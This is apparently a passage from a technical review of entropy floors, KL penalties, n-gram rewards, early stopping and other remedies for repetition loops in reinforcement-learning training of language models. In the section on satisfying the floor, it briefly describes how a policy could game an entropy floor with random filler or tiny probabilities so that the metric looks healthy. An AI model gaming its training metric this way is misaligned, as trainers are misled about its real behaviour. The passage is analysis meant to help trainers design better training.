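| Method | Entropy it tracks | What it does | Accuracy compared with GRPO (%) | Evidence on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched bonus in *Scaling Up RL* | Average entropy | Adds a bonus below the target | Curves only | None for this method |
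| AEnt, from Shen | Average over a reduced vocabulary | Strengthens or weakens a permanent bonus | 46.8 against 45.0 | An observation, with no score |
| *PAEC* | Weighted average, mainly over uncertain positions | Adds a penalty below the bound to a permanent bonus | 32.7 against 30.3 | Indirect: the share of answers that reached the length limit |
| *Entropy Regularizing Activation* | Average over the most uncertain fifth of each answer | Alters the scores used in the update | 50.2 against 45.7 | None |

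Only the switched bonus matches the definition of an entropy floor exactly, and the Nvidia team decided not to use it.

### Repetition in these experiments

None of the four papers tests a strict entropy floor on every token of a language model, and none reports a repetition score. Two of them mention repetition, in circumstances that give reason to doubt that higher entropy prevents it.

The main training run in *Scaling Up RL* used several measures to keep entropy up, including a sampling temperature of 1.2, a high clipping limit and a small KL penalty. Even so, soon after the team added instruction-following tasks, answers suddenly became much longer, mainly because the model kept repeating its answers and failed to produce the end token. The team then began penalising answers that did not end properly, and length fell modestly.

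The run did not use an entropy floor, and the paper does not report the entropy of the repeated passages. A floor might have given the model more chances to stop, but only if the end token was among the plausible alternatives.

In the other case, entropy rose too high. When Shen trained a model with a constant entropy bonus, entropy rose sharply partway through training, and answers grew longer and filled with repeated reasoning patterns that did not improve the score. The adjustable coefficient prevented both the rise in entropy and the growth in length. A true floor would have had no effect at such high entropy, so this case counts against a permanent bonus more than against a floor. It also shows that a model can repeat its reasoning while its token entropy is high, which a floor would not prevent.

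*PAEC* reports one indirect measure of repetition, the share of training answers that reached the length limit. This share began at about 10 per cent, fell quickly and stayed low. An endless loop always reaches the limit, so endless loops must have been rare by the end of training. But the share also includes long arguments that do not loop. The paper shows no equivalent curve for GRPO, and a reward for correct answers already discourages answers that never finish, so there is no reason to credit the penalty with the decline.

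A useful test would need a training setup that reliably produces loops. One candidate is the experiment by Jin, Zhao and colleagues in which a reward for certainty raised the repetition ratio to 0.18. Researchers could repeat it with no floor, a floor on average entropy, and a floor on each token's entropy, and count the loops in each case.

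## What a floor does to the reward

An entropy floor cannot raise the highest reward a policy could earn, and it lowers that maximum if every top-scoring policy has too little entropy. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that a task with finitely many states always has an optimal policy with no randomness. A floor on every token excludes that policy, so the maximum stays the same only if a policy that meets the floor scores just as well. Even if the floor lowers the maximum, it might improve exploration enough to make up for the loss.

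### Exact text

A floor reduces the reward most when only one output is correct. Suppose that output is 500 tokens long, with one correct token and one wrong alternative at each position, and any mistake loses the whole reward. Under a floor of 0.1 nats at every token, the best policy gives each correct token a probability of 0.9795. That policy produces the whole output correctly about 3 times in 100,000, whereas a policy without a floor could do so every time.

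A lower floor does less damage, but it is also less effective against loops. The last column below uses the same assumptions as the earlier example of a ten-token sentence that has begun to repeat. The figures are original calculations, not published results.

| Floor at every token (nats) | Chance that all 500 tokens are correct | Average further copies of the looping sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 4.3 |
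| 0.01 | 52% | 76 |
| 0.002 | 90% | 470 |

No single threshold in the table both protects exact text and keeps loops short. To do both, a floor would have to treat exact text and loops differently.

Lowering the temperature after training recovers much of the accuracy. At a temperature of 0.6, the policy trained to the 0.1-nat floor writes all 500 tokens correctly 45 per cent of the time. But the looping sentence then repeats about 60 more times on average, because the lower temperature removes the randomness that was breaking the loop.

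In most text, the policy can raise its entropy with less loss of reward. If two words suit a sentence equally well, or a proof can begin in two valid ways, the policy can choose between them at random, which gives 0.693 nats of entropy without lowering the reward. It can therefore meet a floor of 0.1 nats on average entropy without losing reward if about one position in seven offers an even choice. The Qwen3-8B answers that Wang, Yu and colleagues measured would meet this floor, since a fifth of the tokens had more than 0.672 nats, which puts the average above 0.13.

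Code, numbers and quotations offer fewer choices. A programmer can name a variable "total" or "sum", but every later use must match the first. An entropy floor on each token would force errors at those later uses, while a floor on the average could let the model make up the entropy elsewhere in the answer.

### Entropy as the price of reward

Researchers disagree about how much a floor costs in practice, and most of them were studying exploration or accuracy, not repetition.

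The least favourable evidence for a floor is in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Cui, Zhang and colleagues trained eleven openly available models from four families, using three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73 per cent and the models made 76 per cent of their eventual gains. The researchers fitted the relationship with the formula

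R = −a·exp(H) + b

where R is performance, H is mean policy entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. On this account, training exchanges entropy for reward until entropy runs out, and performance can rise no higher than b − a.

If the formula holds exactly, a floor of h on mean entropy would keep performance a(exp(h) − 1) below the ceiling. In the experiments by Jin, Gao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 0.366 nats. For a model starting there, a floor of 0.1 nats would remove 24 per cent of the possible gain, and a floor of 0.01 nats would remove about 2 per cent.

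However, the formula describes runs in which nothing held entropy up, and the relationship may change when a trainer intervenes. Cui and colleagues intervened by restraining updates on the tokens that contribute most to entropy collapse. According to verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for a library used in this kind of training, their methods outperformed GRPO by an average of 2.0 per cent on a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 per cent on a 32-billion-parameter one.

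Jin, Gao and colleagues ran a more direct test. They set the target of a switched entropy bonus to 0.3657 nats, the model's entropy before training. The bonus grew stronger after each training step where entropy was below the target and weaker after each step where it was above. Entropy dropped sharply, recovered and then fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and overtook that of the run without a bonus, which had improved quickly and then levelled off. If a and b had stayed the same, the formula would have predicted no improvement over the starting model.

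This is probably the closest published test of what an average floor does to performance, though it covers one model and compares curves on one small benchmark. The clipping experiments described earlier support its result. The run with a higher upper limit ended with more entropy than it started with. According to the formula, it should have ended up worse than the untrained model, but its accuracy more than doubled.

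### Differences between tasks

Jin, Gao and colleagues also correlated entropy during training with scores on seven tests. They trained the model only on mathematics, so the programming and instruction-following tests measure how well its training carried over to other tasks. A negative correlation means scores were higher when entropy was lower.

| Test | Correlation with average accuracy | Correlation with share solved at least once in 64 attempts |
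|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | −0.29 | 0.10 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | −0.19 | 0.42 |
| Minerva (mathematics) | −0.08 | 0.39 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.80 | −0.72 |
| IF-Eval (instruction following) | 0.67 | −0.62 |

The strong negative correlation between entropy and programming ability is consistent with random errors doing more damage in code. But entropy and ability both change during training, so they can be correlated without either affecting the other. The paper calls the correlation for instruction following weak, although its figures of 0.67 and −0.62 do not support that.

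On four of the five mathematics tests, higher entropy was associated with solving more problems at least once in 64 attempts. Average accuracy was only weakly related to entropy. A floor could therefore look useful or useless depending on whether the researcher counts problems solved at least once or averages over all attempts.

### Early collapse and final performance

Petrenko and colleagues argue that exploration needs entropy during training, even if the best final policy has none. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) argues that low entropy also limits the size of later updates, which is similar to the limit Shen proved.

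Petrenko and colleagues compared four training algorithms, including GRPO, with versions that adjust the advantages to preserve entropy. Algorithms whose entropy collapsed early reached significantly lower test accuracy. The gap was clear when Qwen3-8B trained on AppWorld, a set of tasks performed in simulated apps. When two runs had similar entropy until near the end of training, they performed about the same. Models that kept their entropy also learned a new task better afterwards.

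Some of their other evidence is less persuasive. They report that test accuracy rises with cumulative entropy, the total over a run up to a given checkpoint. That total can only grow as training continues, and accuracy usually grows too, so the two would be partly correlated even if entropy had no effect on accuracy. The comparison between algorithms does not have this problem.

Rounding errors were another source of entropy loss. Training software often stores log-probabilities in the 16-bit format bfloat16, and Petrenko and colleagues prove that this inflates the average probability ratio that PPO-style algorithms use for clipping. Unlikely tokens from successful attempts then reach the upper limit too soon. Correcting numerical problems of this kind was enough to reach 79 per cent on AppWorld's normal test and 71 per cent on its harder one, without the modified advantages. If a model is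 losing entropy, it therefore makes sense to check for numerical errors before adding a penalty.

If the exploration argument is right, the best time to remove a floor is near the end of training, when exploration no longer matters and the remaining randomness only causes mistakes. A floor against loops has to stay, because its purpose is to keep the finished model from repeating itself. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* found that entropy fell quickly once its minimum was lowered. The accuracy gains from exploration methods may therefore overstate the benefit of a permanent floor.

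### Gains from lowering entropy

Other researchers have improved models by deliberately reducing their entropy. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in three ways. They fine-tuned models to lower token entropy on their own outputs, used low entropy as the only reward in reinforcement learning, and adjusted next-token scores during generation without changing the model. The rationale, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), is that a model may already be able to reason well but spread some of its probability over worse answers.

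Agarwal and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the low-entropy reward and no labels matched or beat one trained with GRPO on 60,000 labelled examples. Adjusting the scores during generation brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model level with older commercial models such as GPT-4o on SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

These results suggest that a floor could block a useful drop in entropy. But the method that works during generation gets some of the benefit without lowering entropy in training. A trainer could keep a floor during training and sample at a lower temperature afterwards, although that would also make loops last longer.

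The same reward can do serious harm to a weaker model. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) describes a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already gave a fair number of repetitive answers. Rewarding low entropy made the repetition worse, and after a few updates the model wrote the same character whatever the prompt. This is direct evidence that lowering entropy can cause loops, but it does not show that keeping entropy high prevents the loops that arise under other rewards.

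In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested five rewards based on a model's own confidence or on agreement among its answers. They varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per prompt. Accuracy rose and then fell in nearly every setting, and even the most stable runs collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps. Rewards based on entropy often led models to pad their answers with repeated tokens.

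Experiments on individual problems suggest why. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding low entropy over the whole answer. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it had initially preferred, right or wrong. Training changed whether its most likely answer was correct for only three problems.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of entropy from that of useful feedback by giving each answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B a 50 per cent chance of a reward, whether or not it was correct. Entropy fell with PPO-style clipping and rose without it, but accuracy on MATH500 could improve in either case. Without clipping, a distilled Llama model improved from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, then deteriorated sharply around step 150, when its gradients became too large.

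When Chen and colleagues switched to harder problems and kept the clipping, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress, while two stronger models improved. They argue that lower entropy helps a model that already favours correct answers but can entrench the mistakes of one that doesn't. They conclude that entropy does not determine performance.

### Where the positions conflict

Cui and Petrenko disagree less than they first appear to, because a model can gain reward by losing entropy and still do worse in the end if it loses entropy too fast. The gains from minimising entropy are also compatible with the gains from preserving it, since minimising it may help the model write known solutions more reliably, while preserving it may help the model find new ones.

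The studies disagree about whether entropy determines performance. The formula that Cui and colleagues fitted implies that it does for a given model and training setup. Jin, Gao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found strong evidence that it does not: when they changed entropy in their experiments, performance did not follow the formula's curve. The formula is better read as a description of ordinary training than as a limit on what a model with a floor can achieve.

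High entropy does not guarantee progress either. *What Broke & Why* describes a run without entropy control in which entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated, and other runs in which low entropy accompanied real improvement. It recommends reading entropy alongside validation scores, which is sensible for anyone testing a floor.

### Low entropy before reinforcement learning

A model may lose too much entropy during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning begins. In this stage the model learns to imitate worked solutions, and too many passes over the same examples can make its answers nearly identical. The model then has little to learn from under GRPO, which compares its answers with one another.

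Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, work out when this becomes serious. Suppose each answer to a problem is correct with probability p, independently of the others. All g answers in a group then receive the same reward with probability

(1 − p)^g + p^g

and the group contributes no gradient. With eight answers, this happens more than half the time if p is below 0.083 or above 0.917. Doubling the group to 16 answers lowers the first threshold to 0.042.

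They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems and saved five versions at different points during fine-tuning. They then trained each version with GRPO for 400 steps, using eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. The final column gives the highest score during GRPO, where the score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts solves a problem. The figures are averages over three runs.

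| Passes over the examples | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Accuracy before GRPO (%) | Peak success in ten attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1 | 80.6 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3 | 75.0 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9 | 67.1 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3 | 60.8 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7 | 48.1 |

The version with the best accuracy before GRPO had the worst result afterwards. Across the 15 runs, the rank correlation between initial entropy and peak success was 0.69. During one run of the most heavily fine-tuned version, accuracy fell to 2.0 per cent. The formula implies that 85 per cent of groups then had no gradient. A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started with an accuracy between 35 and 41 per cent and did not show this reversal.

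The warning is useful, but the evidence that entropy is responsible is weaker. The three middle versions had nearly the same entropy, yet their results fell steadily with more fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may matter in some other way. The researchers measured entropy only at the first position of each answer and chose their warning level of 0.18 nats to fit this one model. In a fuller evaluation after training, the gap between the least and most fine-tuned versions was much smaller, at 59.7 against 55.3 per cent, and GRPO had lowered success within ten attempts for all five versions.

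The 85 per cent figure is a calculation from accuracy on test problems, not a count of groups during training. Missing gradients would also better explain why a model stops improving than why it gets worse. Aphale and Liu attribute the decline to leftover momentum in the optimiser and to weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters slightly at each step, but they did not test this.

They tried to restore entropy with label smoothing, which adds it indiscriminately by training a model to give a little probability to every token in the vocabulary. In a single run, this raised the most fine-tuned version's accuracy before GRPO to 60.0 per cent, but its peak success in ten attempts was only 21.4 per cent, the lowest in the study. They conclude that entropy is necessary but not sufficient. The result is also a problem for their explanation, because under the formula fewer than 2 per cent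 of groups should lack a gradient at 60 per cent accuracy.

### Satisfying the floor without breaking the loop

A policy can meet a floor without improving the text, for example by giving a little probability to every token in the vocabulary, as described earlier. In the 500-token example, with a vocabulary the size of Qwen's, this would raise the chance of a fully correct output from 0.003 per cent to about 6 per cent. If a flawed reward favours a loop, the same method preserves more of the loop.

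Training may not find that solution quickly. The entropy gradient derived earlier pushes only weakly on very unlikely tokens, so plausible alternatives should gain probability first. But if those alternatives score badly, the reward keeps pushing them down, and over a long run the policy could drift towards giving many tokens a tiny probability each.

A policy can also vary its output without leaving a loop, as in the earlier example of choosing at random between two words. These could even be the same word with and without a capital letter, since many vocabularies have separate tokens for the two forms.

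The policy can even meet a floor on average entropy by adding random text. An answer of 1,000 near-certain tokens could reach an average of 0.1 nats with about 170 added tokens of filler, each an even choice between two words. If the reward checks only the final answer, the filler doesn't lower it. The logged entropy would look healthy even if the original 1,000 tokens were mostly a loop.

### Entropy and overoptimisation

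When the reward measures quality imperfectly, a model can raise its score while its text gets worse, a failure called overoptimisation. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tested whether an entropy bonus could prevent this in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They trained two Pythia models to summarise online posts, using a reward model trained on human preferences and an entropy bonus in place of the usual KL penalty. They then used GPT-4o-mini to judge how often each model's summaries beat reference summaries.

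At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised however strong the bonus was. At 10⁻⁷, the stable runs won about 50 to 55 per cent of comparisons, up from 30 to 35 per cent before reinforcement learning. But a run with no bonus also won roughly 50 per cent, so the lower learning rate probably accounts for most of the improvement.

Every run of the 2.8-billion-parameter model with the bonus overoptimised, and none beat the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Lowering the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁸ did not help, while training with a KL penalty worked well at a rate 20 times higher.

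The two penalties may behave differently because they have different ideal policies. With an entropy bonus of strength α, the ideal policy gives each text a probability proportional to exp(reward/α), so a good summary and a string of nonsense are equally likely if the reward model scores them equally. With a KL penalty, the summary is more likely, because the reference model normally assigns the nonsense a much lower probability.

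Entropy decreased and stabilised in the successful runs and increased in the overoptimised ones. Çağatan and Akgün take this as a sign that entropy makes overoptimisation worse, but the rise could equally be a symptom of the model drifting into unusual text. Either way, a floor would have imposed no penalty while entropy was above it, so it could not have corrected those runs. The KL penalty needed careful tuning too. Çağatan and Akgün examined two KL runs closely, and one of them also overoptimised, although the two runs differed only in the size of the coefficient.

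## Other remedies for repetition

An entropy floor penalises certainty, which is only one feature of a loop. The other remedies target different features, so each catches some loops that a floor misses.

| Remedy | What it measures | When it acts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy floor | Certainty about the next token | In training, below the threshold | Repetition at higher entropy |
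| KL penalty | Distance from the reference model | In training, at every token | Loops the reference model would also continue |
| Repetition penalty in the reward | Repeated phrases in the finished text | In training, once the output is complete | Paraphrase, and loops too short for the rule |
| Reward for token-frequency entropy | How evenly the text uses its vocabulary | In training, once the output is complete | Word order |
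| Early stopping | Long runs of near-certain tokens, or repeated text | While the model writes | Short or varied loops |
| Unlikelihood training | The probability of tokens already used | In training, at every token | Whether the repetition is legitimate |
| Decoding-time penalty | Tokens or phrases already used | While the model writes | The cause of the loop, which stays in the model |

### The KL penalty inside a loop

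Suppose a passage has started to repeat, and the reference model gives the next token of the loop a probability of 0.98. A policy that is completely certain of that token has a KL divergence at that position of

log(1 / 0.98) ≈ 0.020 nats

With an entropy floor of 0.1 nats, the shortfall at the same position would be 0.1, five times the KL divergence of 0.02. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, a loop of 1,000 such tokens would reduce the reward by 0.02 in total, while a correct answer typically earns 1.

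The figure of 0.98 is realistic. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) fed repeated passages to eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. After a single repetition, the median token of the loop already had a probability above 0.95. After 200 repetitions, the median log-odds ranged from 6 to 18, depending on the model. Log-odds of 6 correspond to a probability of 0.9975, and raising that to 1 adds only 0.0025 nats of KL divergence per token. The KL penalty per token therefore falls as a loop continues.

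Strengthening the penalty does not solve this. In the two-token example used earlier, where z is the log-odds of continuing the loop and Δ is the reward advantage of doing so, the KL penalty pushes z down with a force of

β (z − z_ref) p(1 − p)

where z_ref is the reference model's log-odds. The reward and the penalty balance at z = z_ref + Δ/β. However large β is, the policy settles no lower than z_ref, so a reference probability of 0.98 still lets a ten-token sentence repeat about 4.5 more times on average.

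If the reference model is more certain than the floor allows, the KL penalty makes the floor harder to hold, because it pulls the policy back towards the reference model's certainty. With a floor of 0.1 nats, Δ = 1 and a reference model with log-odds of 18, adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 raises the smallest λ that holds the floor from 0.26 to 0.44. These are original calculations, like the others on combined penalties in this section.

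### The KL penalty at the start of a loop

The comparison reverses when the model is about to leave normal text. If the reference model gives the first wrong word a probability of 0.001, a policy that is certain to write that word diverges from the reference by 6.9 nats at that position, about as much as 340 looping tokens at 0.020 nats each.

An entropy floor may not penalize the same mistake. Suppose a policy gives equal probability to two words, one sensible and one nonsensical, and the reference model gives the nonsensical word a probability of one in a million. The policy's entropy is 0.693 nats, far above a floor of 0.1. Its KL divergence from the reference model is about 6.2 nats if that model gives nearly all the remaining probability to the sensible word. The floor depends only on how the policy spreads its probability, while the KL penalty also depends on which words receive it.

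So the KL penalty is better at keeping a policy from producing strange text, and the entropy floor is better at penalizing certainty once a loop has begun. Neither has much effect if its coefficient is tiny. At a coefficient of 0.001, the 6.9-nat mistake reduces the reward by only 0.007.

Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training language models, lists recent recipes that omit the KL penalty, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. When his team trained TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made the collapse in training less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out. The collapse he describes came with long sequences of tool use and was not specifically a collapse into loops.

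### Penalising repeated phrases in the reward

A more direct approach is to count repeated sequences of n tokens or words, called n-grams, and subtract a penalty from the reward. Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, added such a penalty when training Llama-3.1-8B with a reward that depended on length, after the model began padding its reasoning on hard questions with repetition. A very short wrong answer lost 10 points, but this deduction shrank towards zero as a wrong answer approached the length limit. Padding a wrong answer therefore raised its reward, as long as the model stopped before the limit.

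Their rule gives a penalty of 0.05 to each token in any 40-token sequence that repeats an earlier one in the output. The run with this penalty produced shorter reasoning and did better on the tests than the run without it. Both runs also had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which was not enough on its own to prevent the repetition.

Yeo and colleagues found it more effective to penalise the repeated tokens themselves than to apply a single penalty to the whole answer, which doesn't identify the repetitive part. They also discounted later penalties, so that each token was penalised mainly for repetition soon after it. With a discount of 0.99 per token, a penalty 69 tokens later counts half as much, and the total penalty assigned to any one token cannot exceed 5. A milder discount of 0.999 beat no discount on three of four tests, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but was slightly worse on the fourth.

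The 40-token window makes false alarms unlikely, since normal reasoning seldom repeats 40 tokens exactly. It also misses short loops that repeat only a few times. A ten-token sentence must appear five times in a row before any 40-token sequence recurs, although the penalty then covers every copy after the first.

Shorter windows catch loops sooner but also penalise normal writing. *HAPO* (2025), which trains models to reason concisely, tested a penalty on the share of tokens in repeated three-token sequences. Answers got shorter, but accuracy fell by roughly 5, 8 and 9 per cent on three sets of mathematics problems. The researchers suspected that the penalty was too strong and suggested longer sequences and a smaller weight. Mathematical reasoning often has to repeat an expression from one line to the next, and a three-token rule penalises this necessary repetition. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026),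 a system for detecting forged images and text, uses a similar penalty based on the share of three-token sequences that are distinct, with the stated aim of preventing loops.

Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes a rule between these extremes. It uses sequences of five words and considers only those that occur more than five times:

R_rep = −max(share of 5-grams that occur more than five times, highest such count / (number of words / 5))

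The final reward adds 1/13 of this penalty to 8/13 of an accuracy score. For one ten-word sentence repeated 100 times, the penalty is 1/13, or about 0.08. For 1,000 copies of a single word, the formula as written gives about 0.38. A correct answer of moderate length earns 0.62, which is more than even a bad loop loses.

Even this small penalty may have helped, because the rest of the reward did little to discourage loops. An answer without an end token, such as one that looped until the length limit, received an accuracy score of −0.5, the same as a finished wrong answer of more than 3,702 tokens. The training run also used a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, each with a coefficient of 0.001, so its results do not isolate the effect of the repetition penalty.

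*ReasonXL* (2026), on reasoning in several European languages, penalizes sequences of one to five tokens that repeat back to back, single tokens that make up more than 15 per cent of the text, and runs of four or more identical characters. This avoids penalizing expressions that recur in different places. But a sentence of ten different tokens could repeat indefinitely without penalty, because it is too long for the first rule and each token makes up only 10 per cent of the text. Text-based penalties measure repetition more directly than an entropy floor does, but they catch only the patterns that their designers anticipated.

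### Rewarding a varied vocabulary

*ENTRA* measures variety across the whole text, so it does not need to specify a phrase length. Its reward is the token-frequency entropy of the prompt and response, restricted to tokens that it considers unimportant and divided by the highest value possible for the number of tokens:

r = H / log(|T| − k)

where |T| is the length of the text and k is the number of important tokens left out. A token's importance is its log-probability plus a multiple of the average attention that later tokens pay to it. The exclusion protects numbers and other details on which later reasoning depends.

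As shown earlier, the sentence about the quick brown fox has the same token-frequency entropy whether it appears once or ten times. Dividing by the maximum fixes this weakness. If no tokens count as important, the normalised score is 0.93 for one copy and 0.45 for ten. But the score also tends to fall as ordinary text gets longer, because writers reuse common words, so the reward acts partly as a length penalty.

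In tests on Qwen3-8B, *ENTRA* shortened answers by an average of 38 per cent on three English sets of mathematics problems and 54 per cent on three Chinese sets. Accuracy did not fall, and on MATH-500 it went from 94.6 to 94.8 per cent. *ENTRA* shortened the answers largely by cutting repeated checks of an answer the model had already reached. Such checks often use different words each time, so an entropy floor would probably miss many of them.

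The method is less suited to loops of a single token or phrase. Near-certain tokens have a log-probability close to zero, the highest possible value, so the method could score the tokens of an established loop as important and leave them out. The effect would depend on the threshold and on how the trainer recalculates the frequencies. The reward also ignores word order, so a shuffled sentence scores the same as the original.

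### Stopping the output early

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, cut loops short during training instead of penalising them. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), difficult prompts sometimes led the model to write very long, repetitive answers, whose large gradients could destabilise training. MiniMax stopped generation once each of 3,000 consecutive tokens had a probability above 0.99. The paper reports that this prevented the instability and made generation faster. The training objective had no KL penalty.

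The researchers used probabilities because exact text matching missed loops that varied slightly. *Nougat* uses next-token scores for the same reason, and its developers also replaced random tokens in the training examples to make the model less repetitive. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) classified GPT-2 samples as repetitive if their average negative log-probability was below 1, and found this more useful than counting n-grams. Like the other GPT-2 thresholds, this one would not suit newer models, which assign higher probabilities to their tokens. MiniMax's rule is much stricter and requires an unbroken run of high-probability tokens.

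A rule this strict catches only very stable loops. If each looping token has a probability of 0.999, the loop has about a 5 per cent chance of lasting 3,000 tokens. At 0.9999, the chance is 74 per cent. Shorter loops end before the rule applies. The rule could also stop a long but legitimate recitation.

A successful entropy floor could stop the rule from ever applying. At an entropy of 0.1 nats with one plausible alternative, no token has a probability above 0.98, so a loop could continue without ever reaching the 0.99 cut-off. A trainer who used both would have to lower the cut-off or match text instead. *x1* (2026), which trains models to choose a language for their reasoning, uses text matching when generating answers. It stops if the latest fixed-size block of text has appeared earlier in the output. This works however certain the model is, but misses repetition with varied wording.

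Early stopping does not prevent text from degenerating without repetition. As MiniMax extended the length limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, the later parts of some outputs became garbled and their perplexity rose. The researchers attributed this to unbalanced updates, because wrong answers grew longer faster than correct ones and produced large negative gradients near the end of the outputs. They kept the stopping rule, changed how they averaged the loss, clipped the gradients more tightly and lowered the upper limit on the probability ratio. An entropy floor would not have helped, because the garbled text was less predictable than normal text.

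### Unlikelihood training

Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training in 2020, for models that learn by predicting existing text. Alongside the usual reward for predicting the correct next token, it adds a loss for each token c that has already appeared:

−log(1 − p_c)

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to using the token again. The correct next token is exempt.

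The gradient of this loss with respect to the token's score is p_c, which approaches 1 as the model becomes certain, while the gradient of an entropy floor shrinks towards zero. In the two-token example at z = 10, the unlikelihood gradient is about 2,200 times larger than that of a floor with the same coefficient, so unlikelihood training is much better suited to breaking a loop that has already become near-certain.

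The weakness of penalising repeated tokens is that many tokens have to recur. Fan, Ma and Li, in *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (formatted for AAAI 2027), report that a model trained with this kind of penalty shifted towards rare words, and its text became fragmented even though the penalised measure improved. They argue that a model can similarly evade any penalty it can train against. This criticism would also apply to an entropy floor.

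Their alternative compares how often each token occurs with how often it should occur, and stores the correction as a fixed adjustment to the model's output scores, outside the gradient. They tested it on a copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B that they had deliberately overtrained on Wikipedia. Two-token repetition fell from 0.073 to nearly zero. However, repetition was low to begin with and came from overtraining rather than reinforcement learning, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work on severe loops that arise during reinforcement learning.

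### Penalties applied while the model writes

Decoding-time penalties lower the scores of tokens that would repeat earlier text. They need no training and leave the policy unchanged. Sometimes raising the sampling temperature is enough. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5 got stuck repeating a paragraph in 27 of 1,500 calls at a temperature of zero. When those 27 calls were rerun at the recommended temperature of 1.0, 25 finished normally.

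Top-p sampling can make a loop inescapable by removing every alternative to the next token, and Chen and Wang measured how often this happens. With a threshold of 0.9, between 71 and 100 per cent of repeated passages, depending on the model, had no alternative token at any position by the last ten repetitions. Without top-p sampling there was always some chance of escape, but it was often too small to matter. At a temperature of 0.6 without top-p sampling, Qwen3-4B still kept looping until it reached the length limit in 53 of 360 attempts at tables, lists and other structured text, compared with 59 under its usual settings.

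A fixed penalty only raises the level of certainty at which the loop becomes inescapable. Subtracting 3 from the looping token's score moves that level from 0.9 to 0.9945, which many loops exceed. A penalty that keeps growing with each repetition eventually overcomes any finite score advantage the looping token has.

DRY, a widely used sampler for models run on personal computers, penalizes repetition more heavily the longer the repeated passage is. To protect formatting, it restarts its count of the passage's length at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, so loops in structured text can escape the penalty. In tests on six models, all 199 loops that survived DRY had no more than seven tokens between such marks. Chen and Wang added a penalty that grows with the number of repetitions instead of their length. Across 1,800 structured outputs from five models, loops fell from 167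 with DRY alone to 34 with both penalties, and loops that reached the length limit fell from 150 to zero.

DRY's original penalty also lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by between 2.5 and 14.2 points. It applies to matches of only three tokens, so it penalises reused expressions, as the three-token reward in *HAPO* did. Replacing it with the repetition count restored the accuracy, and only one of the 1,800 structured outputs looped to the limit. Neither version of DRY suits a user who wants repetition. When asked to repeat text exactly, models succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time without a penalty and about 10 per cent with one.

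### A decoding penalty during training

Some trainers apply these penalties while the model generates its training answers, which can affect what it learns. *Iteration 30. Solve RL Collapse* (2025) is one practitioner's log of training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write programs that solve visual puzzles from ARC, a reasoning benchmark. After about 5,000 steps, the model began filling its 1,024-token limit with repeated text. The practitioner turned on a repetition penalty in the sampler, which makes tokens already used less likely to appear again. The model's output after that included gibberish. In a later run, the answers that reached the limit contained no obvious repeated phrases but made no sense.

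The penalty may have contributed, since programs have to reuse variable names and brackets. The trainer may also have calculated its updates from the model's unpenalised probabilities, even though the sampler chose tokens using the penalised ones. But the log contains no controlled test of either explanation. The practitioner suspected that the model made one mistake and then lost track of its task.

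Raising the KL coefficient in steps from 0.002 to 0.04 seemed to delay the overlong answers but did not prevent them. Some combinations of settings avoided the collapse, but then the reward stopped improving. These results come from a single project in which several settings changed over time, so they are mainly a reason to read samples of the text as well as track a repetition score.

### Combining remedies with a floor

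A KL penalty combines well with an entropy floor if the penalty's coefficient is small. The penalty discourages strange words that the floor would allow, and a small coefficient only slightly weakens the floor inside a loop. The floor is still needed because the reference model may also assign high probability to continuing the loop.

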